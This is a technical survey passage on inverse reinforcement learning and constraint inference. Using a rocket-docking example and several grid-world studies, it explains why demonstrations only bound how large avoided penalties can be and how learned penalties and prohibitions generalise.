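Stuart Armstrong worked through a case with two such penalties in a blog post, *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*. A rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from a space station. On each turn it moves by its current velocity and then changes that velocity by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3. It docks when it is at the station with zero velocity. Positions and velocities wrap around after 100 values, which gives 10,000 states and 70,000 state-action pairs. The reward has four features:

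| Feature | True weight |
|---|---|
| Docked at the station | +1 |
| Every turn | −1 |
| Acceleration of ±2 (passengers are uncomfortable) | −10 |
| Acceleration of ±3 (some passengers die) | −1,000 |

The docking bonus cancels the cost of each turn after the rocket arrives. The best journey accelerates by 1 for six turns, covering 15 squares, and brakes by 1 for six turns, covering the other 21. It takes 12 turns and never uses an acceleration of ±2 or ±3. Armstrong concludes that a program cannot learn the relative size of the two penalties from this journey, even if it knows all four features.

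The journey does set a minimum for each penalty, because stronger acceleration would have saved time. With accelerations of 0 and ±1, the rocket can cover at most 30 squares in 11 turns, so it would need stronger acceleration to arrive earlier. The table shows the fewest uses of stronger acceleration that would be enough to do so, without discounting. The break-even penalty is the number of turns saved divided by the number of uses.

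| Turns to dock | Uses of ±2 | Break-even penalty for ±2 | Uses of ±3 | Break-even penalty for ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 3/5 | 2 | 3/2 |
| 8 | impossible | – | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | impossible | – | 6 | 5/6 |

The pilot turned down all of these journeys, so the penalty is at least 2/3 of a turn for each use of ±2 and at least 3/2 turns for each use of ±3. Journeys that combine the two accelerations do not raise either minimum. The true penalties are 15 and 667 times these values, but the 12-turn journey would be optimal for any penalties above the minimums.

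The observed behavior would still be optimal if the two penalties were swapped, with 1,000 for ±2 and 10 for ±3. But in an emergency where each turn of delay carried a penalty of 100, an agent with the true penalties would dock in 9 turns, using ±2 five times, while an agent with the swapped penalties would dock in 7 turns, using ±3 six times and killing passengers.

### Acts the pilot had no reason to try

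*Goal completion: the rocket equations* gives an earlier version of the example, in which the state also records whether the passenger is alive and whether a pair of dice is still attached to the windshield. The dice fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. Death has a penalty of 1,000 and losing the dice has none, but in every demonstration the passenger survives and the dice stay on. Armstrong asks whether a program could tell that the two outcomes are penalized differently.

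Inverse reinforcement learning can infer penalties for acts never observed, to a limited extent. An acceleration of ±3 would have saved time but killed the passenger, so the pilot's restraint implies a positive minimum penalty for killing the passenger. Overshooting would have lost the dice, but it would also have wasted time, so the pilot would have avoided it anyway and the minimum penalty for losing the dice is zero. The pilot may still have valued the dice, since a pilot who treasured them would have flown the same way.

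A reader commenting on the post compared these minimums to shadow prices in linear programming, which measure how much a solution would improve if one constraint were slightly looser. Only constraints that restrict the solution have a shadow price above zero. The reader suggested a program could report an unstated penalty of "at least n units" and ask whether it was real or the experts had just lacked creativity.

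Another reader pointed out that human pilots might spend ten turns on a paper checklist before launch. A program that assumed the pilots were optimal would infer a penalty for leaving sooner. The minimum penalties in the table depend on the same assumption. If the pilot never considered an acceleration of ±3, or the controls did not allow it, its absence is not evidence about the passengers.

### A missing feature

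Armstrong then removes ±3 from the example and supposes that the program has no feature for ±2, only the features for being docked and for each turn, with their correct weights. The best policy for that reward uses ±2 freely and docks in 9 turns, while the pilot takes 12.

The discounted total of the docked feature is γ¹²/(1 − γ) for the pilot and γ⁹/(1 − γ) for the fast policy, so an algorithm that matches feature expectations looks for a slower policy to mix with the fast one. If it may also consider the opposite weights, which reward every turn spent away from the station, it finds a policy that never docks. A mixture that follows the fast policy with probability γ³ and otherwise never docks matches the pilot on both known features, since γ³ × γ⁹ = γ¹².

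With γ = 0.9, the mixture docks after 9 uncomfortable turns 73% of the time and never docks the other 27%. The pilot always docks after 12 comfortable turns. Both earn −7.2 on the known features. If the mixture accelerates at random whenever it is not going to dock, it earns about −57 once the penalty of 10 for each use of ±2 is included. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not apply here because it covers only rewards that the features can express.

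More demonstrations would not solve the problem. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that gives the rocket a random position and velocity on the first turn, so that the demonstrations include docking from all over the state space. Even then, some mixture of docking fast and never docking matches the known features.

But the program could detect that something is missing, because no weights on the two known features make a 12-turn journey the best one. If docking has positive value, the best policy takes 9 turns, and if it has negative value, the best policy never docks. A soft-optimal model could obscure this evidence by treating the slow journey as random mistakes.

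### Partial goals and proposed features

One of several remedies Armstrong suggests is to give the program part of the reward, such as the −1 for each turn. This fixes the unit of measurement, so it makes sense to call a penalty "at least 2/3 of a turn". It can also help when people are inconsistent, because the program can treat departures from a known trade-off as noise.

Armstrong adds that actuaries might be able to supply the ratio between discomfort and death. Suppose they say that ±3 is 100 times as bad as ±2. The minimum penalty for ±3 then rises from 3/2 to about 67 turns, because the penalty for ±2 is at least 2/3. There is still no upper bound on either penalty. If the actuaries also said that one use of ±2 was as bad as ten turns of delay, both penalties would be known exactly, without any contribution from the demonstrations.

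Armstrong proposes that when a feature is missing, the program guess one by comparing the pilot's actions with those of the mixture and choosing the candidate that best separates them. "Accelerates by ±2" works immediately. If the program tries "accelerates by +2" first, its next policy speeds up gently but brakes hard, so it adds "accelerates by −2" and then reproduces the pilot's behaviour. The program needs a short list of plausible candidates, because a feature that records every difference between the pilot and the mixture would separate them perfectly but be useless elsewhere.

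*ELEMENTAL* (2024) automates a similar loop for robots. A vision-language model writes the features as code, an IRL algorithm fits their weights, and the model revises any feature whose count differs between the demonstration and the learned behaviour. Such a loop can reveal that the pilot avoids ±2. But once the learned rocket avoids it too, the counts match, and comparing them cannot distinguish a penalty of 1 from one of 10.

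Armstrong would also let the program ask people about its candidate features, especially when many different weights fit. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives another reason to ask, because it assumes that a demonstrator may pay more attention to some features than to others. If the demonstrator paid no attention to a feature, every weight on it gives the data the same likelihood, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the person considered the feature unimportant or just wasn't thinking about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) works out from the demonstrations which features remain unclear, then asks about those.

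### Negative examples

People can also give a program examples of what not to do. Armstrong observes that they usually choose something they think the program might plausibly do and that would have unusually bad consequences. They rarely choose something trivial or the worst thing imaginable. Such an example shows that the program should avoid the act, but not how bad the act is.

In the rocket example, the instruction "never accelerate by ±3" adds little. If it means only that the time saved is not worth the harm, the pilot's journey already implied that. The instruction would be more useful if the program had not been given the feature, or if the pilot had avoided ±3 by accident.

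Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat an emergency stop, one kind of negative example, as a comparison in which stopping is better than carrying on. They tested this on grids with lava, where the true weights included −8 for standing on lava and −2 for standing next to it. When they chose the feedback at random, emergency stops led to better policies on new grids than comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The stops usually came just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in their contact with it.

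Larian and colleagues prove that the order reverses with unlimited feedback, when comparisons between arbitrary trajectories narrow down the weights more than emergency stops, corrections or demonstrations do. In the rocket example, someone who prefers a 9-turn journey with five uses of ±2 to a 9-turn journey with two uses of ±3 reveals that ±3 is at least 2.5 times as bad as ±2. Someone who prefers one use of ±3 to a delay of 1,100 turns reveals that its penalty is no greater than the penalty for that delay, without anyone having to die. Such answers are evidence about the penalty only if people's hypothetical choices match their real ones.

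### Demonstrations from emergencies

Armstrong's last suggestion is to watch the pilot in unusual situations, such as a rush to deliver medical supplies. Suppose the observer knows that each turn of delay now carries a penalty of 100 and that the penalties for acceleration haven't changed. The pilot docks in 9 turns with five uses of ±2. Docking in 10 turns would have taken only three uses, so the total penalty for the two extra uses is at most 100, and the penalty for each use of ±2 is at most 50.

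The pilot could also have docked in 8 turns by using ±3 twice and ±2 three times. Its choice not to implies that the penalty for ±3 exceeds the penalty for ±2 by at least 50. This one emergency therefore rules out the swapped penalties, but it puts no upper bound on the penalty for ±3. The pilot behaves the same way whenever the penalty for a turn of delay is between 20 and 1,980. It uses ±3 only above 1,980, so a long record of moderate emergencies would not reveal whether the penalty for ±3 was 1,000 or 1,000,000.

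*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how few emergencies an observer needs if it can design them. The paper splits the reward into a known part, which changes from task to task, and an unknown part, which stays the same for a given person. By adjusting the known part, the observer can find each unknown reward with the same repeated halving that Amin and Singh used when they changed the environment. If the delay cost at which the rocket's pilot starts using ±3 lies between 0 and 2,048, ten well-chosen emergencies would narrow it to a range of width 2.

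However, the search needs cases on both sides of the switching point, and on one side the pilot kills passengers. A simulator could supply those cases, and so could a person who reviews plans before anyone carries them out. Amin and colleagues analyse this kind of review for tasks that the observer cannot choose. The program proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is clearly worse than optimal. With d unknown weights and a tolerated loss of ε, the number of bad proposals is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε).

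### What a soft-optimal model adds

With unlimited data from a soft-optimal demonstrator, an observer would learn how often the demonstrator commits even a terrible act. The observer could then identify the penalty for an avoidable act, provided that the features pass the tests described earlier. If the record is finite and contains no violations, the observer can determine the penalty hardly any better than before.

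If the feature never occurs, its observed count is zero, but the count expected under the model is positive for any finite weight. The likelihood gradient is the observed count minus the expected count, so it is always negative, and a program that follows it keeps increasing the penalty without ever reaching a maximum. For the same reason, the program may treat a cell that nobody happened to visit as forbidden.

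Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, where they call it separation. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from a survey of the 1964 US presidential election. No black respondent supported the Republican, Barry Goldwater, so the best estimate of the coefficient for race was minus infinity. The software still printed a finite number, which depended on how many iterations it had run before stopping. An IRL program that stops after a fixed number of steps will likewise report a penalty that depends on that number.

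A large dataset does not prevent separation. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a closely related model fitted to about 5.5 million observations. An infinite estimate also does not mean that the demonstrator would never commit the act, as *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) stresses. Gelman and colleagues also warn against the common fix of deleting variables until the estimates become finite, because this typically removes the strongest predictors. In the rocket example, this fix could remove the penalty for killing passengers.

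Their own solution is to add a prior, which makes very large coefficients less plausible before anyone sees the data. In one of their medical examples, the prior changed an estimate of −20.99 with a standard error of 888.74 to −6.74 with a standard error of 1.22. Much of the new estimate's precision comes from the prior.

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two options that differ only in that one of them breaks a rule, and it never breaks the rule. The most probable penalty, in units of the temperature, depends heavily on the prior:

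| Prior for the weight, centred on zero | Most probable penalty |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 (Gelman and colleagues' default) | 5.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 7.2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 11.4 |

An observer who reports the average instead of the most probable value would get about 83 from the last prior. Gelman and colleagues chose their default because coefficients as large as 10 are rare in the regressions they see, but a penalty for killing someone may well be that large.

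### How many choices would be enough

An observer who does not want to rely on a prior can report a lower bound. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, gives a method for data whose best estimate is infinite: find the parameter value at which the observed data would have had a probability of only 5%. An agent with penalty c breaks the rule with probability 1/(1 + eᶜ), so the probability of 100 choices without a violation is

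(1 + e⁻ᶜ)⁻¹⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when c is about 3.5, which is therefore the 95% lower bound. The bound rises slowly with more data:

| Choices without a violation | 95% lower bound on the penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 66,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7 |

Each tenfold increase in the data raises the lower bound on the penalty by only about 2.3. An agent with a penalty of 10 breaks the rule about once in 22,000 choices, and one with a penalty of 1,000 effectively never does. To tell them apart with 95% reliability, the observer needs about 66,000 choices. If the agent has three equally good safe options instead of one, it breaks the rule a third as often, and the observer needs about 200,000 choices. A record of that length without violations shows only that the penalty is more than 10. Establishing a lower bound of 1,000 would take about 3e¹⁰⁰⁰ choices,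 a number with more than 400 digits.

Here too, the penalty is easier to measure when breaking the rule brings a larger benefit. If the benefit is 8 temperature units, an agent with a penalty of 10 breaks the rule 12% of the time, and 24 choices without a violation are enough to exclude that penalty. To measure a penalty of 1,000, the observer would need situations in which breaking the rule is worth almost 1,000.

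## Simulations that try to recover planted penalties and prohibitions

Nobody knows exactly how much a real pilot would give up to avoid killing a passenger, but in a simulation the experimenter sets this penalty as part of the reward. The experimenter computes how an agent with that reward would behave and samples demonstrations. An IRL method then receives the demonstrations but not the reward, and the experimenter compares its estimate with the true reward.

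Recovering planted penalties in simulation is an easy test, because the demonstrator usually follows the decision rule that the method assumes and has a reward that depends only on the listed features. A method that fails in simulation is unlikely to succeed with people. A success can mean less than it seems to, because an estimate that reproduces the behaviour may still put the penalties in the wrong places or get their sizes wrong.

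### Finding what is forbidden

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, planted prohibitions instead of penalties. They assume the observer already knows the agent's ordinary reward, such as one that favors shorter paths, and wants to find the hard constraints, which are the states, actions or features the agent must avoid altogether. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, and accelerations that a particular engine cannot produce. The method treats the legal limit and the physical limit the same way.

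In the maximum-entropy model, each extra unit of return makes a trajectory e times as likely. Forbidding something removes every trajectory that contains it. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of p, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The single constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any of the demonstrations.

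On the muddy grid, suppose the observer knows the penalties for steps and turns and the goal bonus, but nothing about the mud. The muddy route would then return 18 and the upper route 10, so the model gives the upper route a probability of only 0.03%. If all 100 journeys take the upper route, forbidding the mud in the model raises the probability of each journey to 100%.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single journey through the mud would rule this one out. Because the soft-optimal agent with a mud penalty of 9 crosses the mud 27% of the time, the method would find no constraint and would also miss the penalty.

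Scobee and Sastry also have to limit which constraints the method may consider. If it could forbid any combination of state-action pairs, the best fit would always come from forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do. Each constraint it considers forbids a single state, action or feature. The method adds the constraint that removes the most probability, and repeats until the fit stops improving by more than a threshold. They prove that two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would remove. For longer lists, they guarantee at least 63%.

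Their main experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with some cells coloured green or blue. The agent could move in eight directions and travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. Its known reward was the negative of the distance covered. From 100 demonstrations, the method correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states.

It did not find every constraint. The diagonal move up and to the left was also forbidden, but an agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever make that move, so the observer could learn almost nothing from its absence in the demonstrations.

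The stopping rule determines the size of this blind spot. By Scobee and Sastry's measure, a constraint that removes a share p of the expected journeys improves the fit by −log(1 − p). The method stops adding constraints when the improvement would fall below a threshold, which they set at 0.1, so it ignores any constraint that removes less than 9.5% of the journeys it currently expects, however many demonstrations it has.

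Lowering the threshold would reveal more of the true constraints but also add more false ones. A harmless cell that the agent visits on 10% of its journeys has a 35% chance of being absent from ten demonstrations and a 0.003% chance of being absent from 100. The experiments likewise produced more false constraints when there were fewer demonstrations or the threshold was lower. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted journeys matched the demonstrated ones closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false.

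Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned an ordinary reward from walks across the empty floor, then used the walks around the obstacle to infer which one-foot squares were forbidden. The method found an obstacle in the middle of the room but marked only some of its squares, because forbidding those already made paths through the others unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle.

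### Penalties of 50 on a grid

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the prohibitions with penalties, so that an agent can break a rule when the alternative is worse. They kept the 9-by-9 grid and used these rewards:

| Part of the reward | Value | Known to the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Straight move | −4 | Yes |
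| Diagonal move | −4√2, or about −5.7 | Yes |
| Reaching the goal | +10 | Yes |
| Each penalised cell, action or colour | −50 | No |

The feature list has 92 indicators: 81 for the cells, 8 for the moves and 3 for the colours (blue, green and none). In the main tests, 10% of moves failed and produced a random action. Glazier and colleagues generated grids with six blue, six green and six penalised cells in random places, and a start at least eight moves from the goal. They drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations.

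They model the agent's reward as the known base reward minus an unknown residual, which contains the penalties. They then fit the residual by maximum-entropy IRL.

The base reward supplies the unit of measurement. An observer who knows that a straight move has a reward of −4 can say that a penalty of 50 is equivalent to twelve and a half straight moves. The observer can also use the base reward to detect a wrong temperature. If the agent's temperature were 2 and the observer assumed 1, every estimated reward would be half its true size. A straight move would then appear to have a reward of −2, leaving an unexplained bonus of 2 per straight move in the residual.

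Knowing the base reward does not remove the other ambiguities, because the residual has a free weight for each of the 92 features. The colour indicators are redundant with the cell indicators. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, describes the colour indicators as recording the colour of each cell, so the indicator for blue is the sum of the indicators for the six blue cells. A penalty of 50 on blue therefore gives the same reward as a penalty of 50 on each blue cell, or as penalties of 25 on blue and 25 on each blue cell.

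The program's search method determines which of these it reports. If the search starts with all weights at zero and the demonstrator avoids the six blue cells equally, the weight on blue moves six times as fast as the weight on each cell. The search ends with a penalty of about 43 on blue and 7 on each blue cell. Together these give the correct penalty for a blue cell on this grid, but the penalty would be too small by 7 on a new grid with blue cells in other places.

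The weights on moves have a similar problem. Unless the agent bumps into an edge, every journey between the same two cells has the same surplus of rightward over leftward moves. Adding 1 to the penalty for each move with a rightward component and subtracting 1 from the penalty for each move with a leftward component therefore changes the return of all such journeys by the same amount. The observer could attribute a penalty to the wrong direction and still predict those journeys just as accurately.

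### What the error rates measure

Glazier and colleagues did not score the method by how close its penalties came to 50. They first converted each penalty into what they call the probability that a transition is constrained:

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ)),

where σ combines the standard deviations of the base reward and the full reward. They count a false positive when there is no constraint but the estimated ζ exceeds the true ζ by more than a tolerance. A false negative is the corresponding shortfall where there is a constraint. In the 2022 version they explain that probabilities allow comparisons with methods for hard constraints and between environments with different scales.

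Both error rates fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, and with a tolerance of 0.2 the method almost never added a constraint that did not exist. In a direct comparison on Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and moves that always succeeded, the method made fewer errors than theirs when demonstrations were scarce and about as many when they were plentiful.

But ζ depends on the ratio of the penalty to σ, and σ grows with the penalties. Suppose that a fifth of all transitions carry a penalty of 50, and ignore the much smaller variation in the base reward. Then σ is about 14 and ζ is 93%. If the program estimated every penalty at 25, σ would be about 7 and ζ would still be 93%, so estimates at half the true size would score as perfect.

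Errors in the size of a single penalty can also go uncounted. With σ at 14 and a tolerance of 0.2, an estimate of either 30 or 500 for a true penalty of 50 does not count as a false negative. A cell with no penalty can receive an estimate of 12, the reward lost in three straight moves, without counting as a false positive. The published error rates are therefore evidence that the method locates penalties correctly, but not that it estimates their size accurately.

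ζ is also not a probability that expresses confidence, because an estimated penalty of 50 gives the same ζ whether it comes from ten demonstrations or ten thousand.

The experiment could have tested the recovered penalty sizes, because failed moves make them measurable. If every move succeeded, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 would almost never enter a cell with a penalty of 50 to save a few moves, and its behaviour would look the same with a penalty of 500. When 10% of moves turn into one of eight random actions, each move made next to a penalised cell has a 1.25% chance of entering it. With a penalty of 50, that risk lowers the expected reward by 0.625. If two routes are equal except that one includes a single such move, the agent takes the riskier route 35% of the time with a penalty of 50 and 22% of the time with a penalty of 100. A few hundred such choices would be enough to tell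 the two penalties apart.

### Step, goal and distance weights

EconIRL, a Python package for IRL and its economic counterpart, dynamic discrete choice, includes a simulation in which the weights are the planted quantities. As EconIRL's *Gridworld navigation* describes it, a soft-optimal agent travels across an 8-by-8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a discount factor of 0.95. In each period it can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, and every move succeeds. The reward has three parts:

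- a weight of −0.1 on every period before the goal
- a weight of 10 on reaching the goal
- a penalty of 0.1 times the distance to the goal, divided by 16

Each of three runs used 500 agents observed for 20 periods. EconIRL then compared each method's estimated choice probabilities with the true ones, using a distance on which 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result. The table shows some of the twelve methods:

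| Method | Distance from the true choice probabilities | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point (economics) | 0.0004 | 3 of 3 |
| Conditional choice probabilities (economics) | 0.0081 | 3 of 3 |
| Copying the observed actions | 0.1298 | 3 of 3 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.3632 | 0 of 3 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.6152 | 0 of 3 |

The two methods from economics reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, but EconIRL leaves their estimated weights out of the results because, it says, the choices do not separately identify them. According to the paper, the step and distance features have the same value whichever action the agent takes, so they "cancel out of every choice probability". That would mean two of the three weights have no effect on behaviour.

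The features cancel out of the immediate comparison between actions, but they still affect choices through future rewards. An agent that moves towards the goal now will incur a smaller distance penalty in the next period and will stop incurring the step cost sooner. If the distance penalty were 100 instead of 0.1, the agent would hurry to the goal. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, a page of proofs for the same package, notes that state-only features can still affect dynamic choices, and that the rank calculation behind the simulation's explanation is sufficient for identification but not generally necessary.

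The feature test described earlier shows which weights the behaviour determines. If a change in the three weights leaves the policy unchanged, the resulting change in reward must be a shaping term, v(s) − 0.95v(s′), for some function v. From any cell the agent can stay or move to a neighbour, and only the goal bonus depends directly on which it chooses. So v must have the same value in every cell except the goal, where it is zero. The shaping term is then also the same in every cell before the goal.

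The distance feature is not the same in every cell, since the agent can be anywhere from 1 to 14 moves away. Its weight therefore cannot change, and the behaviour determines it. The step weight can change if the goal weight rises or falls by 19 times as much, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. This is the trade-off between step costs and goal bonuses again, and it leaves one undetermined combination of weights where EconIRL counts two:

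| Weight | Planted value | What the behaviour determines |
|---|---|---|
| Step | −0.1 | Neither its size nor its sign |
| Goal | 10 | Only the goal weight minus 19 times the step weight, which is 11.9 |
| Distance | 0.1 | Its exact value, given unlimited data |

This calculation assumes that the agent receives the bonus once. Under a literal reading of EconIRL's formula, the agent receives it again in every period after arrival. The rate of exchange would then be 0.95 instead of 19, but the step and goal weights would still trade off against each other, and the behaviour would still determine the distance weight.

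The 20-period limit does not help, because it applies only to the recording, and the agent plans as though the task had no deadline.

The distance weight is hard to estimate because its effect is small. For an agent 14 moves from the goal that will otherwise go straight there, waiting one period adds about 0.06 to the total distance penalty. One move from the goal, it adds 0.006. All 500 agents start 14 moves away, but the standard error of the log odds of waiting on the first move is still at least 0.09, larger than the effect. Using all 10,000 recorded choices would help, although a small error in the goal weight could account for part of the remaining effect.

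EconIRL also suggests that maximum causal entropy IRL did badly because its search can drift along the undetermined directions, and reports that the policy collapsed in one of the three runs. Drift alone cannot explain the result, because moving along an undetermined direction changes the weights but not the predicted behaviour. The search procedure is a more likely cause, since it did not converge in any run. The nested fixed-point method, which fits an equivalent model of choice, came within 0.0004 of the truth.

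The package's source code calls the same kind of grid a benchmark for recovering planted parameters, and here the default discount factor is 0.99. If the bonus is received once, the exchange rate is 99. A program that returned a step weight of 0 and a goal weight of 19.9 would reproduce the behaviour exactly, but it would appear to have nearly doubled the goal weight. EconIRL could avoid this by fixing one of the two weights in advance or by scoring the combination that the data determine.

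### Is an avoided state forbidden or only costly?

In these simulations the experimenter tells the method whether to look for prohibitions or penalties, but an observer of real behaviour has to decide which to look for. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual way to infer constraints, using the example of an agent that seeks the shortest path across a grid. The program first plans a direct path. Because the expert did not take that path, the program marks as infeasible a region on it that the expert never visited. It then plans a new path around that region and compares it with the expert's, marking further regions until the two paths match.

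The argument depends on knowing the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that methods of this kind avoid the problem by assuming the observer can see the rewards. If the agent wants only to reach the goal quickly, it must have had some reason to take a longer path. But that reason could be a finite penalty, for which the data give only the one-sided bound discussed earlier.

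The path also does not show which part of the direct route caused the detour. If the route crosses three cells that the expert never entered, forbidding any one of them is enough to explain the detour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual answer, which is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, and presents it as a way to guarantee identifiability. But in this example three sets, each containing one cell, are equally small.

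An observer can sometimes tell a penalized state from a forbidden one without seeing a violation, from the risks the agent accepts. Suppose an exactly optimal agent makes a single move next to a dangerous cell, with a 1.25% chance of slipping into it, to save one straight move, which is worth 4. The penalty can then be at most 4/0.0125, or 320. If the cell were forbidden, so that the agent had to keep the probability of entering it at zero, the agent would not have made that move. This inference requires both the observer and the agent to know the chance of slipping.

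Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction. They define a hard constraint as one that requires the expected total cost to be as low as possible, usually zero, and a soft constraint as one that requires it to stay below some positive budget, so the agent may occasionally enter a very costly state. Glazier and colleagues instead use "soft constraint" to mean a penalty with no budget. The two uses are closely related, because an agent with a budget behaves as though it maximised the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is just large enough to keep it within the budget. In a single environment, a penalty of λ times the cost can therefore replace the budget.

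### States that are dangerous and states that are only unvisited

Even when a real prohibition exists, a program may learn the wrong set of forbidden states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which it has already happened. Control theorists call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

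A car driving towards a cliff at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s². A careful driver therefore never travels at that speed within 40 metres of the edge, and a program that learns from such drivers will forbid that speed anywhere in this zone. This constraint predicts those drivers correctly, but it depends on their brakes. A car that brakes twice as hard needs only 20 metres, so the constraint would keep it unnecessarily far from the edge. A car that brakes half as hard needs 80 metres, so it could satisfy the constraint when it was already too close to stop.

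Scobee and Sastry's method is designed to produce such a zone. If every action in a state is forbidden, their program also forbids the actions that lead there with certainty, then repeats the check until nothing changes. Because the program builds the zone from the original prohibition and the known transitions, it could rebuild the zone for a different car. A program that learns only the finished zone cannot tell how much of it is due to the cliff and how much to the car's brakes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain on which it would flip over, a failure set that the designer would find hard to specify by hand.

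Unvisited states cause a different error. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of traveller on a 6-by-6 grid. One preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The program received ten unlabelled trajectories from each kind and had to sort them into groups, estimate each group's preferences and find the constraints the groups shared.

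It correctly marked the water cells as forbidden. It also marked several cells without water, including an ordinary cell near the top right corner, because no traveller had gone there. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited coverage of the demonstrations. If each traveller has a 10% chance of visiting a harmless cell, that cell has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 trajectories, so some errors of this kind are likely even on a small grid.

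Using two kinds of traveller reduces the problem, since grass-lovers may use a cell that rock-lovers ignore, but it does not help with cells that are out of the way for both. The simulation did prohibit water, but the demonstrations could not have distinguished this prohibition from a penalty. The feature list includes water, so a large enough penalty on it would also have explained why both kinds of traveller stayed away.

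### Penalties and hard constraints in a new environment

If a penalty and a prohibition can explain the same demonstrations, an observer might as well use whichever is easier to learn. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that inferring constraints is ordinary IRL. Methods for inferring constraints usually solve three nested problems: searching for a cost function, adjusting the multiplier λ that enforces it, and training a policy. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if every non-negative multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate. Since the policy depends only on λ times the cost, the program can learn that product directly, which reduces the problem to IRL with a known reward and an unknown penalty.

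They tested the idea on five simulated robots from the benchmark study, with constraints that mostly limited how far the robot could move in one direction. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. Averaged over the five robots, basic IRL earned about as much reward as the leading constraint method or somewhat more, and violated the constraint less often. A version with several improvements, such as a term that discourages penalties on states the expert visited, did better on nearly every measure.

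The improved version also worked with imperfect demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues tested it on one of the robots, using datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. Both their method and the constraint method kept violations close to zero, whereas an earlier IRL method earned no reward before its first violation.

The scores measure behaviour and do not compare the learned costs with the true ones. Hugessen and colleagues also caution that the results varied a lot between runs, and that the two approaches trained the policy with different algorithms. They conclude that IRL can be competitive, but not that it is always better.

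In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that a penalty is easier to learn than an explicit constraint. Their upper bound on the number of samples is smaller for a penalty by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9, though comparing upper bounds does not prove that the true requirements differ by this much. They object that the penalty may fail when the environment changes.

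In one example, an agent can take a path with a reward of 2 that passes through an unsafe state, or a safe path with a reward of 1. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe state explains this choice, because it lowers the unsafe path's return to 0.9. In a new environment, the unsafe path has a reward of 2.1 and the safe path has a reward of 0.9. The penalty lowers the unsafe path's return only to 1.0, so an agent trained with the penalty takes that path. An agent that has learned never to enter the unsafe state still takes the safe path.

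Yue and colleagues found the same result on four small grids. The demonstrations came from grids where the goal was worth 1 and 5% of actions were random. In the new versions, the goals were worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of actions were random. The learned penalties led to violations in these new versions, but with the learned constraints, costs fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

This was a severe test for penalties, because a penalty just large enough to outweigh a goal worth 1 cannot be expected to outweigh a goal worth 15. A large enough penalty would have fitted the original demonstrations equally well and still outweighed the goal after the change. The prohibition is the largest penalty, and it fits the demonstrations no better than the others do.

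The learned prohibition worked because the planted rule was a prohibition. Suppose instead that the unsafe state had only a finite penalty of 1.5, and that in a new environment the path through it had a reward of 10 and the other path a reward of 1. An agent with the learned penalty of 1.1 would go through the unsafe state, which is the best choice, with a true return of 8.5. An agent with the learned prohibition would take the other path and get 1.

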